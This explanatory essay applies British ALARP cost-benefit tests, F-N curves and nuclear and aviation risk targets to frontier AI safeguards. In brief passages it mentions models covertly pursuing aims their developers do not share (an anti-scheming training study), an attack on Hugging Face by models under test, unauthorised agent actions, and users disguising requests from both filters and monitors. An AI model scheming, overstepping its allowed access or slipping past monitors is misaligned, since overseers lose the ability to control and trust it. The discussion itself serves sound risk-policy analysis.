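The amount a company has to spend on reducing a risk can be surprisingly small, even when an accident could kill many people. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. With each death valued at £1,336,800 (in 2003 prices) and the injuries at lower figures, removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that, or about £93,000. The amount is small because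 the chance of an explosion over the plant's whole life is only 1 in 4,000.

### A safeguard for a frontier model

Suppose a frontier model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people, perhaps because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could halve that chance by checking the identity and purpose of everyone who asks for advanced help with biology. These figures are invented.

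Without the checks, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths means 100 expected deaths a year, and the checks prevent 50 of them. At $13 million per life, slightly less than the US transport department now uses for a statistical life, preventing those deaths is worth $650 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $6.5 billion a year to prevent them. If the checks cost $1 billion, the developer must introduce them, even with a factor of 2, which sets the limit at $1.3 billion a year.

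Now suppose the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

| Yearly chance without the checks | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value at $13 million each | Spending required at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | $65 billion | up to $650 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | $650 million | up to $6.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | $6.5 million | up to $65 million |

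If the chance is really 1 in a million, the same billion-dollar checks cost fifteen times more than the test can require, and the developer may refuse them. If it is 1 in 100, the developer could refuse hardly any measure. The disproportion factor matters much less than the probability, because raising it from 3 to 30 changes the answer tenfold, while the two ends of the table differ by a factor of ten thousand.

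HSE expects companies to test their calculations against this sort of error, but it has smaller errors in mind. It warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure's cost exceeds the limit by less than that margin, the company has no compelling case for refusing it. A margin of a hundred would make almost any safeguard compulsory. A developer could refuse the identity checks, for example, only if they cost more than $650 billion a year. A later section discusses whether numerical limits make sense under that much uncertainty.

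The assumption that the checks halve the risk is just as doubtful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which applies British safety engineering to frontier AI, gives the example of a training method that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used against scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. In their tests the rate of scheming fell from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, but nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of a disaster. If the remaining cases are the ones the model hides best, the chance may have fallen by much less than a factor of ten.

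The example also shows a gap in the three bands. If the million victims could be anyone among the world's eight billion people, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 80 million, far below HSE's floor. Judged only by individual risk, a hazard that kills 100 people a year on average would be broadly acceptable, and the ALARP test would never apply to the developer. HSE avoids this by judging accidents with many victims separately, as the next section explains.

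### Whose costs, and is delay one of them?

HSE counts only the costs that fall on the duty holder, the company legally required to control the risk. These include installing and running the measure, training staff and any lost output, minus whatever the measure saves. HSE ignores the company's ability to pay, so the same test would apply to a small AI developer as to a rich one.

HSE's narrow approach leaves out a lot when applied to AI. If an overcautious filter refuses a medical researcher's question, the developer counts only the lost sale, not the researcher's loss. If a safeguard delays a model that would have helped to find a drug, the developer doesn't count the patients' loss at all. Koessler and colleagues treat how much weight to give safety costs as an unsettled question of values. There is a case for the narrow approach, since a company asked to estimate its product's benefits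 to humanity will tend to give a high figure. As a regulator, HSE allows itself to consider a wider range of factors than operators may. Similarly, a government could weigh the lost benefits of AI when it wrote the rules, and the developer would then apply those rules to its own costs.

The same division of labour between companies and government applies to the argument that a careful company would only lose ground to reckless rivals. HSE gives the example of a railway operator that raises its fares. Some passengers may switch to their cars, which are more dangerous, but the operator need not consider this, because it controls only the risks of its own railway. That question is for government. By analogy, an AI developer could not refuse a safeguard on the ground that its customers would go to a less careful competitor. Governments could still consider that danger, and could respond by holding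 the competitor to the same requirement.

Delay counts as a cost, within limits. If work on an oil platform stops production for a month, the oil is still in the ground, so HSE lets the operator count little more than the interest on the late revenue. Output that is lost permanently counts in full. Delaying a frontier model looks more like a permanent loss, because a newer model may replace it within months and the sales missed before launch don't come back. Suppose the model in the example would earn $1 billion a month and the identity checks take three months to build. The delay would cost $3 billion, well under the $6.5 billion that the test can require in the first year alone. At the lower probability of 1 in a million, the limit is $65 million, which would cover about two days of delay.

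A developer can reduce the cost of delay by building the checks while the model is still in training. HSE expects operators to do the equivalent, and to fit safety work into planned shutdowns where they can. Each developer would also lose less from a delay if a regulator required the same safeguard of all of them, since much of the loss comes from being overtaken by competitors.

### Reasonably practicable, by what standard?

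British inspectors rarely do calculations like these. They usually compare what a company does with established good practice, found in official codes, guidance and technical standards, and assume that whoever wrote the standard has already balanced cost against risk. A factory that fits the recommended guard to a machine has normally done enough, and it is not allowed to use a cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving the guard off.

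Frontier AI has few settled industry standards, and Feakins and colleagues count this among the most significant obstacles to arguing that an advanced system is safe. ALARP appears in IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier developers mostly work with capability thresholds or with the risk that a model adds to some baseline. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of ALARP, so developers could not fill the gap just by copying one another.

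Where there is no established good practice, HSE explicitly compares risk and cost. The comparison normally starts from the present state of the plant, but for an installation that is still being built it starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. A new AI model is more like an installation under construction, so an AI regulator could start from a safeguard that at least one developer already operates, such as filters on questions about pathogens, and ask every other developer to match it or prove that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The standard would then rise as the best developer improved. This method suits a fast-moving field better than a fixed list of measures, though it could discourage a company from being the first to show that an expensive safeguard is feasible.

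The timing of the comparison also matters. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model misbehaves in tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but they argue for safety mainly from decisions made throughout the design. For a language model, one such decision is whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Leaving it out before training may be fairly cheap. Removing it afterwards could mean training the model again, and the developer could then say, perhaps truthfully, that the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE accepts a similar argument for old industrial plants, which may remain riskier than new ones because refitting them costs more. If AI developers had to apply ALARP only at release, they would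 get the same concession for a model that is weeks old.

Feakins and colleagues also propose ALARP as a way to handle extinction risk. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite and ordinary risk assessment would fail. Under ALARP, the developer could still deploy the model once further precautions became grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. Someone has to put a finite value on the loss or set a limit on the risk that doesn't depend on that value.

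The ceiling is also necessary for cases where a business depends on a risky design. HSE says that it could not reject a design when the very essence of the business depends on it, and could only ask for the risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, though it expects such cases to be rare. A frontier developer could plausibly claim that very capable general-purpose models are the essence of its business, and ALARP alone would then let the model go ahead however large the remaining risk. The British scheme does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk, but a company that adopted ALARP without a ceiling would lack that limit.

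### Too vague, or too strict?

Some critics of ALARP complain that nobody can know in advance what it requires. The factor may be 2 or 30, the courts decide case by case, and a company may learn that it did too little only after someone has died. The European Commission, by contrast, took Britain to court on the ground that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" were too lenient on employers, and lost in 2007.

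This vagueness matters less when the operator must prove its case and a regulator can review the proof. Frontier AI mostly lacks such a regulator. If a developer told the public its risks were "as low as reasonably practicable", it would be relying on its own judgment of the disproportion factor, the costs and the danger, and outsiders could do little to check the claim unless it published all three.

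The other worry is that the rule stifles innovation. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes HSE staff, warns that too much pessimism about new models blocks advances that would benefit society, and that too much optimism gets people killed. Its test case is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The paper compares three ways of working: a human inspector who checks every image at £350 each, the network alone, and a hybrid in which the network passes on to the inspector any weld it classifies as having one of the two more dangerous kinds of defect.

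On 246 test images, the network wrongly cleared 2 of the 64 cracked welds and 7 of the 45 with gas pores. The researchers combined these error rates, and the uncertainty in them, with the costs of inspection, repair and failure. To make the comparison as hard as possible for the network, they assumed, unrealistically, that the human inspector never makes a mistake. Even so, the hybrid came out best when more than 82.4 per cent of the welds were sound if all the defects were pores, or more than 87.2 per cent if they were all cracks. The same network could therefore be a sensible choice on some construction projects but not others.

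Their method selects the option with the lowest expected cost, so it counts a pound of damage the same as a pound spent on inspection and doesn't give safety the extra weight that gross disproportion requires. Weighting damage by a factor of 3 or 10 would be easy and would favour the human inspector. Applying the method to frontier models is harder. The team could count the network's mistakes and put a price on a failed weld. A frontier developer can count how often testers get past its filters, but it has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate how often a bypass would lead to one.

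## Does one disaster that kills many count for more than many that kill one?

Limits on individual risk miss hazards like the hypothetical AI model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Engineers assess such hazards with an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people. A regulator draws a limit line on the graph and checks whether the curve stays below it. The slope of the line reflects how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones that kill the same number in total.

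### Building the curve

Suppose an analyst finds three ways a chemical plant could kill its neighbours. The figures are invented, and frequencies are per million years to avoid long decimals.

| Accident | Deaths | How often | At least this many deaths (F) | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash fire | 2 | 2,000 | 2,240 | 5,000 | 125,000 |
| Tank explosion | 20 | 200 | 240 | 500 | 1,250 |
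| Gas cloud | 200 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 12.5 |

To get F, the analyst starts with the frequency of the worst accident and adds the frequencies of the others one at a time. Only the gas cloud kills 200, so F at 200 deaths is 40. The gas cloud and the explosion both kill at least 20, so F at 20 deaths is 240. All three accidents kill at least 2, so F at 2 deaths includes them all. On the graph, these values form a descending staircase. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number by ten and accidents of very different sizes fit on one page.

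A limit line usually has the form F = C/N^a, where C fixes its height. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −a. At a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, and at −2 it has to be a hundred times rarer. Both limits in the table pass through the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year (200 per million years) for accidents that kill 50 or more. The works meets the limit with a slope of −1 but fails the one with a slope of −2, and the gas cloud is the only reason it fails.

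A slope of −1 is often called risk-neutral. Ten deaths once in 1,000 years and a hundred deaths once in 10,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year, so they fall on the same line. A steeper slope reflects disaster aversion, the view that a hundred deaths in one accident are worse than a hundred deaths in separate ones.

### The lines that regulators drew

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority drew the best-known early line in a 1967 paper on where to put nuclear reactors. Engineers at the time tended to sort accidents into credible ones, which they designed against, and incredible ones, which they ignored. Farmer proposed a continuous limit instead. His horizontal axis measured radioactive iodine released rather than deaths, and his line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer.

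The British limit comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the danger was just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion of 1 in 5,000 on that decision, so the figure reflects what one government tolerated in one place and has the same weaknesses as other revealed preferences. HSE applies it to everything a company runs on one site, or to a whole pipeline or railway line, and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

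HSE fixed a single point and left the slope open, referring readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other numbers of deaths. The risk consultants Burnup and Smith observe that HSE defines clear boundaries for individual risk but only gives guidance on societal risk. The AI model's chance of killing 50 or more people is 1 in 10,000 a year, half the British limit, so on a literal reading it passes. If the line continues from the Canvey Island point at a slope of −1, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year, and the model's risk is 10,000 times that. At −2 the limit is 1 in 2 trillion. The criterion was not designed for accidents this large (a later section deals with extending such lines to the whole human population), but the example shows that a limit at one level of severity does very little to constrain the risk of much worse accidents.

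Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 guide from the Dutch nuclear regulator whose limit on the yearly probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. The guide allows a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, and up to 1 in a billion for accidents that kill 1,000 or more.

For a wider comparison, Koessler and colleagues cite the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. Regulators agree much less on accidents that kill many people than on individual risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability they call acceptable ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

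| Limits for 1,000 deaths, per year | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| United States, standard for liquefied natural gas | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, nuclear | 1 in 1 billion | |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Much of the spread comes from the slope. The American line has a slope of −1 and the Dutch line is steeper, so the Dutch limit is ten times stricter at 10 deaths and a thousand times stricter at 1,000. The consultancy Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* calls the Dutch criterion so restrictive that it raises a question about its merits. Some of the spread may also come from what each limit covers. Some methods divide the risk of transporting a dangerous cargo by the length of the route, which the Federal Railroad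 Administration survey advises against. If a 100-kilometre route and a 1,000-kilometre route each cause one expected death a century, the longer one looks ten times safer per kilometre, although both are expected to kill the same number of people.

As with spending per year of life saved, existing practice gives a developer or an AI regulator no single number to copy.

### Are large disasters worse than their death toll?

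The case for a steep slope is that a count of deaths misses some of the harm. If 200 people in one small town die in a night, the hospital cannot cope, the school may have no teachers, and the survivors have lost the neighbours who would have helped them. The same 200 deaths scattered across a country leave every town able to function. A community that loses enough people never recovers. A disaster can also destroy trust in a whole industry and in the officials who licensed it, which harms people who were never in danger.

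The argument against giving disasters extra weight is that it leads to more deaths overall. Suppose a safety budget can prevent either one accident that kills 100 people or 150 separate deaths. A regulator who scores accidents by the square of the death toll will prevent the disaster, and 50 more people will die than if the budget had prevented the separate deaths.

Disaster aversion also conflicts with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980. Suppose a project is certain to kill one known person in a group of a hundred, but could be rearranged so that each of the hundred faces an independent 1 in 100 chance of death. Most people would think the second arrangement fairer. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the second arrangement has a 26 per cent chance of killing two or more people. Spreading the risk raises the chance of multiple deaths, which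 a disaster-averse rule penalises.

Regulators often assume that the public is disaster-averse. The Federal Railroad Administration survey, for example, states as a fact that people consider one crash that kills ten worse than ten crashes that kill one each. The psychological evidence is mixed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die to the certain death of 400, which is the opposite of disaster aversion. When the same options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of a second group chose the certain outcome. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) studied what people would pay for safety on the London Underground, where an accident could kill many at once. People valued preventing a death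 there about 50 per cent more than preventing one on the roads, apparently because passengers have little control over the danger. The possible size of an accident seemed to matter little.

Slovic argued in 1987 that the number of deaths is a poor guide to the social cost of an accident. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it severely damaged the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that the technology was out of control. A train crash that kills dozens may change little. If he is right, the social cost depends on the kind of accident at least as much as on its size, and no slope can represent it.

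This evidence casts doubt on a general public preference for steep lines. But the studies concern tens or hundreds of deaths, so they provide little evidence about disasters that kill a million. The argument about communities that cannot recover gets stronger with scale, because a larger disaster can also make a national health service or food supply fail, causing further deaths that the original estimate left out.

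### Evans and Verlander's objection

Even after a regulator has settled on a slope, the limit line itself poses a problem. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines can lead to judgments that are unreasonable and inconsistent with one another.

The unreasonable verdicts arise because only one point on the curve matters, the one where it comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* gives an example with the limit F = 0.01/N. One system has a single type of accident that just touches the line, so it causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another touches the line at every number of deaths. Its expected deaths per year are the sum of F over all values of N, because an accident that kills ten people counts towards F at every N from 1 to 10. If the line stops at 1,000 deaths,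 the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. Both systems are "just tolerable", but the second causes about 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use the limit F = 1/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. They apply it to two deliberately dangerous systems. The first has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and the second has 0.01 a year, each killing 100. A system's score is the largest value of F divided by the limit, and a score above 1 is intolerable. Both systems score exactly 1, which is just tolerable. For the pair, the limit should be the sum of the two limits, 2/N. The pair has 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55.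 It has 0.01 a year with 100 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The pair therefore scores 0.55, well inside the limit, although neither system has changed.

If both frequencies in the example rise by half, each system scores 1.5 and is intolerable on its own, but the pair scores 0.825 and passes. An operator with two plants that ought to close could keep both open by having the regulator assess them as one.

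A regulator can limit this abuse by defining in advance what counts as one system, as HSE does with its rule about sites, pipelines and railway lines. That works reasonably well for a fenced chemical plant. It would be harder for an AI developer, because its models share training data, code and safeguards, and its products often run several models together, so the verdict would depend on where someone drew the boundary.

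### Expected disutility

Evans and Verlander instead propose giving each accident a harm score, multiplying it by the accident's yearly frequency, and adding up the results to get the expected disutility. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is expected deaths a year, which is 0.016 for the chemical works in the table. Because these totals add across systems, two systems that each meet their own limit always meet the combined limit.

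A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can still give them extra weight, for example by scoring each accident as the square of its deaths. In the table, the gas cloud accounts for half of the expected deaths but 95 per cent of the squared score. This method makes the regulator state how much worse a large accident is, whereas a steep line only implies it.

A slope of −2 means weighting an accident by the square of the number of deaths. Høj calculates that if one death alone counts as 7 million Swiss francs, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 7 trillion francs at a slope of −2 and 7,000 trillion at a slope of −3. The world's yearly income is less than 100 trillion. A million deaths would count as 7 million trillion francs at a slope of −2. The officials who chose steep lines probably did not intend such values. Høj recommends directly estimating the indirect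 damage of a large accident, such as the cost of rebuilding a town or closing an industry, and adding it to the deaths.

This approach seems better where the indirect damage can be estimated, but it has two drawbacks. The answer depends on a harm function that someone has to choose and defend, and a total averaged over all accidents can look acceptable even when it includes a small chance of an enormous one.

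### What the curves are still good for

An F-N curve lets an inspector see at a glance how plants with the same expected deaths differ. Two plants with 0.016 expected deaths a year may be very different to live beside if one has frequent small fires and the other a rare gas cloud. The curve also shows which type of accident is of most concern, and so where to look first for safety measures. HSE uses the curves to compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters that people have to live with anyway. It acknowledges that the method has drawbacks but found it helpful "in the absence of much else". The page where HSE publishes the 2001 criteria was updated in July 2024 and still presents them as the approach its inspectors use.

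The most useful lesson for frontier AI is probably that a risk limit should cover disasters of different sizes. A rule such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people" sets only one point on the graph of probability against deaths. Unless the rule adds more points or a slope, a developer could meet it with a model whose only possible accident kills a billion.

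## How did nuclear power and aviation arrive at their numerical targets?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, based its targets on the risks of death that people near a plant already face. Aviation authorities based theirs on the accident record of earlier aircraft.

### From Three Mile Island to the 1986 goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. For two decades engineers had no way to calculate the chance of a reactor accident, so they designed plants to withstand a set of imagined severe accidents, making pessimistic assumptions about each one. The government's Reactor Safety Study introduced the first method for calculating the risk in 1975. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody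 had quantified the risk that the regulator accepted with each licence before then.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and about half of its core melted, though the containment building held most of the radioactive material. A presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its philosophy on reactor safety. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed trial limits in 1980. The commissioners issued a draft policy in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years. After workshops and public comment, they adopted the final policy in August 1986.

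The policy sets two goals in words. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other societal risks. This second goal was not very demanding when the competitor was coal, because the advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from a large power station.

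The commissioners set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1 per cent. For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The resulting yearly limits are 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer, which imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. HSE's floor of 1 in a million lies between the two limits.

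The commissioners defended 0.1 per cent by saying that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that small. They added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant. The percentage is therefore a judgement, like HSE's factor of ten between the risk limits for workers and the public. Because it is a percentage of the risk from other accidents, a country with dangerous roads could allow riskier reactors than a country with safe ones.

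The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer limit really concerns individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people live nearby. The same is true of the limit on prompt deaths. The goal for society never included a numerical limit based on the number of victims in a single accident, as an F-N curve does. The policy also set no limit on contaminated land. NRC staff raised this omission in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, where radiation killed very few people but more than 100,000 had to leave their homes. In 2013 the commissioners decided to update their cost-benefit guidance instead.

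### Targets that an engineer can use

To calculate a neighbour's chance of death, an analyst has to estimate what breaks, how much radioactive material escapes, which way the wind blows and how quickly people leave. Each estimate adds uncertainty, so NRC staff wanted targets that depended on fewer of them. For core damage, they chose a frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

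Setting a target for radioactive releases was harder. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". The staff gave up on a definition in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits. In 1997 they proposed a limit of one large early release per 100,000 reactor-years, where "early" means before the people nearby can evacuate. A plant that only just meets the core-damage target therefore needs a containment that fails early in no more than one in ten core melts.

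Chauncey Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, argued in 1981 that the owner's wish to protect its investment was often a stricter constraint than public safety. This is plausible for core damage, which ruins the reactor even if nothing escapes. But Starr accepted that the NRC would have to set requirements for equipment that protects the public but not the plant, such as the containment. An AI developer likewise has a commercial reason to prevent failures that its customers would notice, and a weaker one to prevent harm to third parties.

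The targets do not bind individual plants. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Inspectors check a plant against detailed regulations, and the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with them is adequately safe. The staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations are strict enough and to decide which upgrades to require at existing plants, because an upgrade beyond adequate protection must bring a substantial safety gain and be worth its cost. A cut in core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial. William Travers, then the agency's senior staff official, described the policy statement as "not a regulation" in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001). The commissioners declined to issue the revision he recommended, and the 1986 text still stands.

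The NRC kept this approach in its newest rules. Since 29 April 2026, developers of new reactors have been able to use an optional licensing route called Part 53, which requires risk measures that the NRC finds acceptable (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The 1986 health limits are one acceptable choice, but applicants can propose others. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explains that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". Some commenters wanted the health limits written into the rule, and others complained that applicants could not predict which of their own measures the NRC would accept. The flexibility helps designs such as molten-salt reactors, for which "core damage" may have no clear meaning, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to compare the risks of different plants.

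### What the accident record can show

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The best-known accidents with severe core damage are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. If every reactor had exactly met the NRC's target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be about 2 worldwide and 0.5 in the United States.

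| Record | Expected at the target | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| World, counting accidents | 2 | 3 | 32% |
| World, counting reactors | 2 | 5 | 5% |

The record is a little worse than the target but broadly compatible with it. The last row looks the worst partly because it counts the three Fukushima reactors as independent accidents, although one tsunami disabled them all. The count also leaves out smaller fuel melts, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, which would make the record look worse. The NRC had no authority over the Soviet or Japanese plants, so their accidents are weak evidence about American plants.

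The American record alone is too short to give a precise accident rate. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000. The United States has had no core melt since 1979, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or three centuries with roughly a hundred reactors.

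A few early accidents can disprove a very low estimate of meltdown risk, but even decades without an accident can't confirm it. For example, if the world's reactors melted down only once in a million reactor-years, the chance of the three accidents that have happened since 1975 would be about 1 in 750,000.

### One in a billion

Aviation engineers had more accidents to learn from than nuclear engineers did. When authorities set the target for large passenger aircraft, past flights had averaged about one serious accident per million flight-hours from causes related to the aircraft or its operation. Failures of the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrics, caused about a tenth of these. The authorities reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from all systems combined to one per 10 million flight-hours.

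That figure applies to the whole aircraft, but engineers assess one type of failure at a time. The authorities therefore assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, a round number not based on a count. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they divided one in 10 million by 100, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its total risk would be five times the target.

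The official term for a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour is "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, defines as not expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and a failure at the limit has about a 6 per cent chance of ever happening. But if all 100 failure conditions are at their limits, the expected number of catastrophes is six. In practice, most are probably well below their limits.

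No manufacturer can test a part for a billion hours, so engineers calculate such low failure rates from the rates of separate channels. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Because this calculation depends on the channels being independent, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, does not rely on it alone. The FAA guidance document *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells engineers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft to land safely anyway.

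Less serious failures have looser limits. The authorities sort failures into four classes by their effect.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

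### The 737 MAX

This scheme depends on putting each failure in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty reading caused it to push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after a similar failure in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

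Boeing's engineers had classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". They assumed that the pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure, which on the accident flights also set off a confusing series of other warnings. During development Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA staff who worked on the certification did not know.

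The allowed probability of a major failure is 10,000 times higher than that of a catastrophic one. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor could not have passed. The one-in-a-billion target was sound, but nobody applied it to the failure that brought the aircraft down.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate. A 2024 FAA rule, *System Safety Assessments*, changed the certification requirements by standardising the criteria for these assessments, partly to reduce the risk from new flight-control technology.

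An AI developer that sorted failures by severity would face the same difficulty. An AI agent's unauthorised action may be minor or catastrophic depending on how quickly a person notices and stops it, and the developer would have to guess the response time in advance.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Reactors and airliners do much the same job every day for decades, so engineers can learn something about one year from the year before. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and a new model may be able to do things the old one could not. Everyday AI failures, such as a filter missing a forbidden request, can be counted over far more trials than aviation provides, but those counts don't show how often a miss would lead to a catastrophe.

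Reactor analysts get around the same problem by combining the recorded failure rates of pumps and valves. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. If developers published every such incident and the number of hours their agents had worked, outsiders could calculate a rate, much as the NRC does with reactor-years. That would be useful and fairly cheap, though it would give the rate of incidents, not catastrophes.

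The calculations also require parts that engineers can test separately. Some AI safeguards come close to this, since a developer can test a filter and then the monitoring behind it. Multiplying the two failure rates would be risky, though, because a user who disguises a request from the filter may well have disguised it from the monitor too. The model itself has no separate parts, like pumps or valves, to test. Aviation engineers face a similar problem with software, and they do not normally assign it a failure rate. Instead, they control how carefully developers specify, write and check it. Sassofia reports that regulators extended these qualitative controls to whole aircraft functions as systems became more integrated. Applied to a language model, the aviation approach would probably set requirements for how to build it without giving a probability of failure.

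The harm from a single accident is also bounded in both industries. An airliner crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, and a reactor contains a known quantity of radioactive material. The worst AI accident might kill everyone. The next section discusses the problems this raises for any numerical limit.

The FAA can ground an aircraft and the NRC can deny a reactor licence, whereas neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. But the FAA and NRC are not fully independent. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX certification work on the FAA's behalf, and in 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC to get more reactors built (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, 2026). A numerical target gives some protection against such pressure because officials who relax it have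 to do so openly, but the 737 MAX shows that a company can get around a target without anyone changing it.

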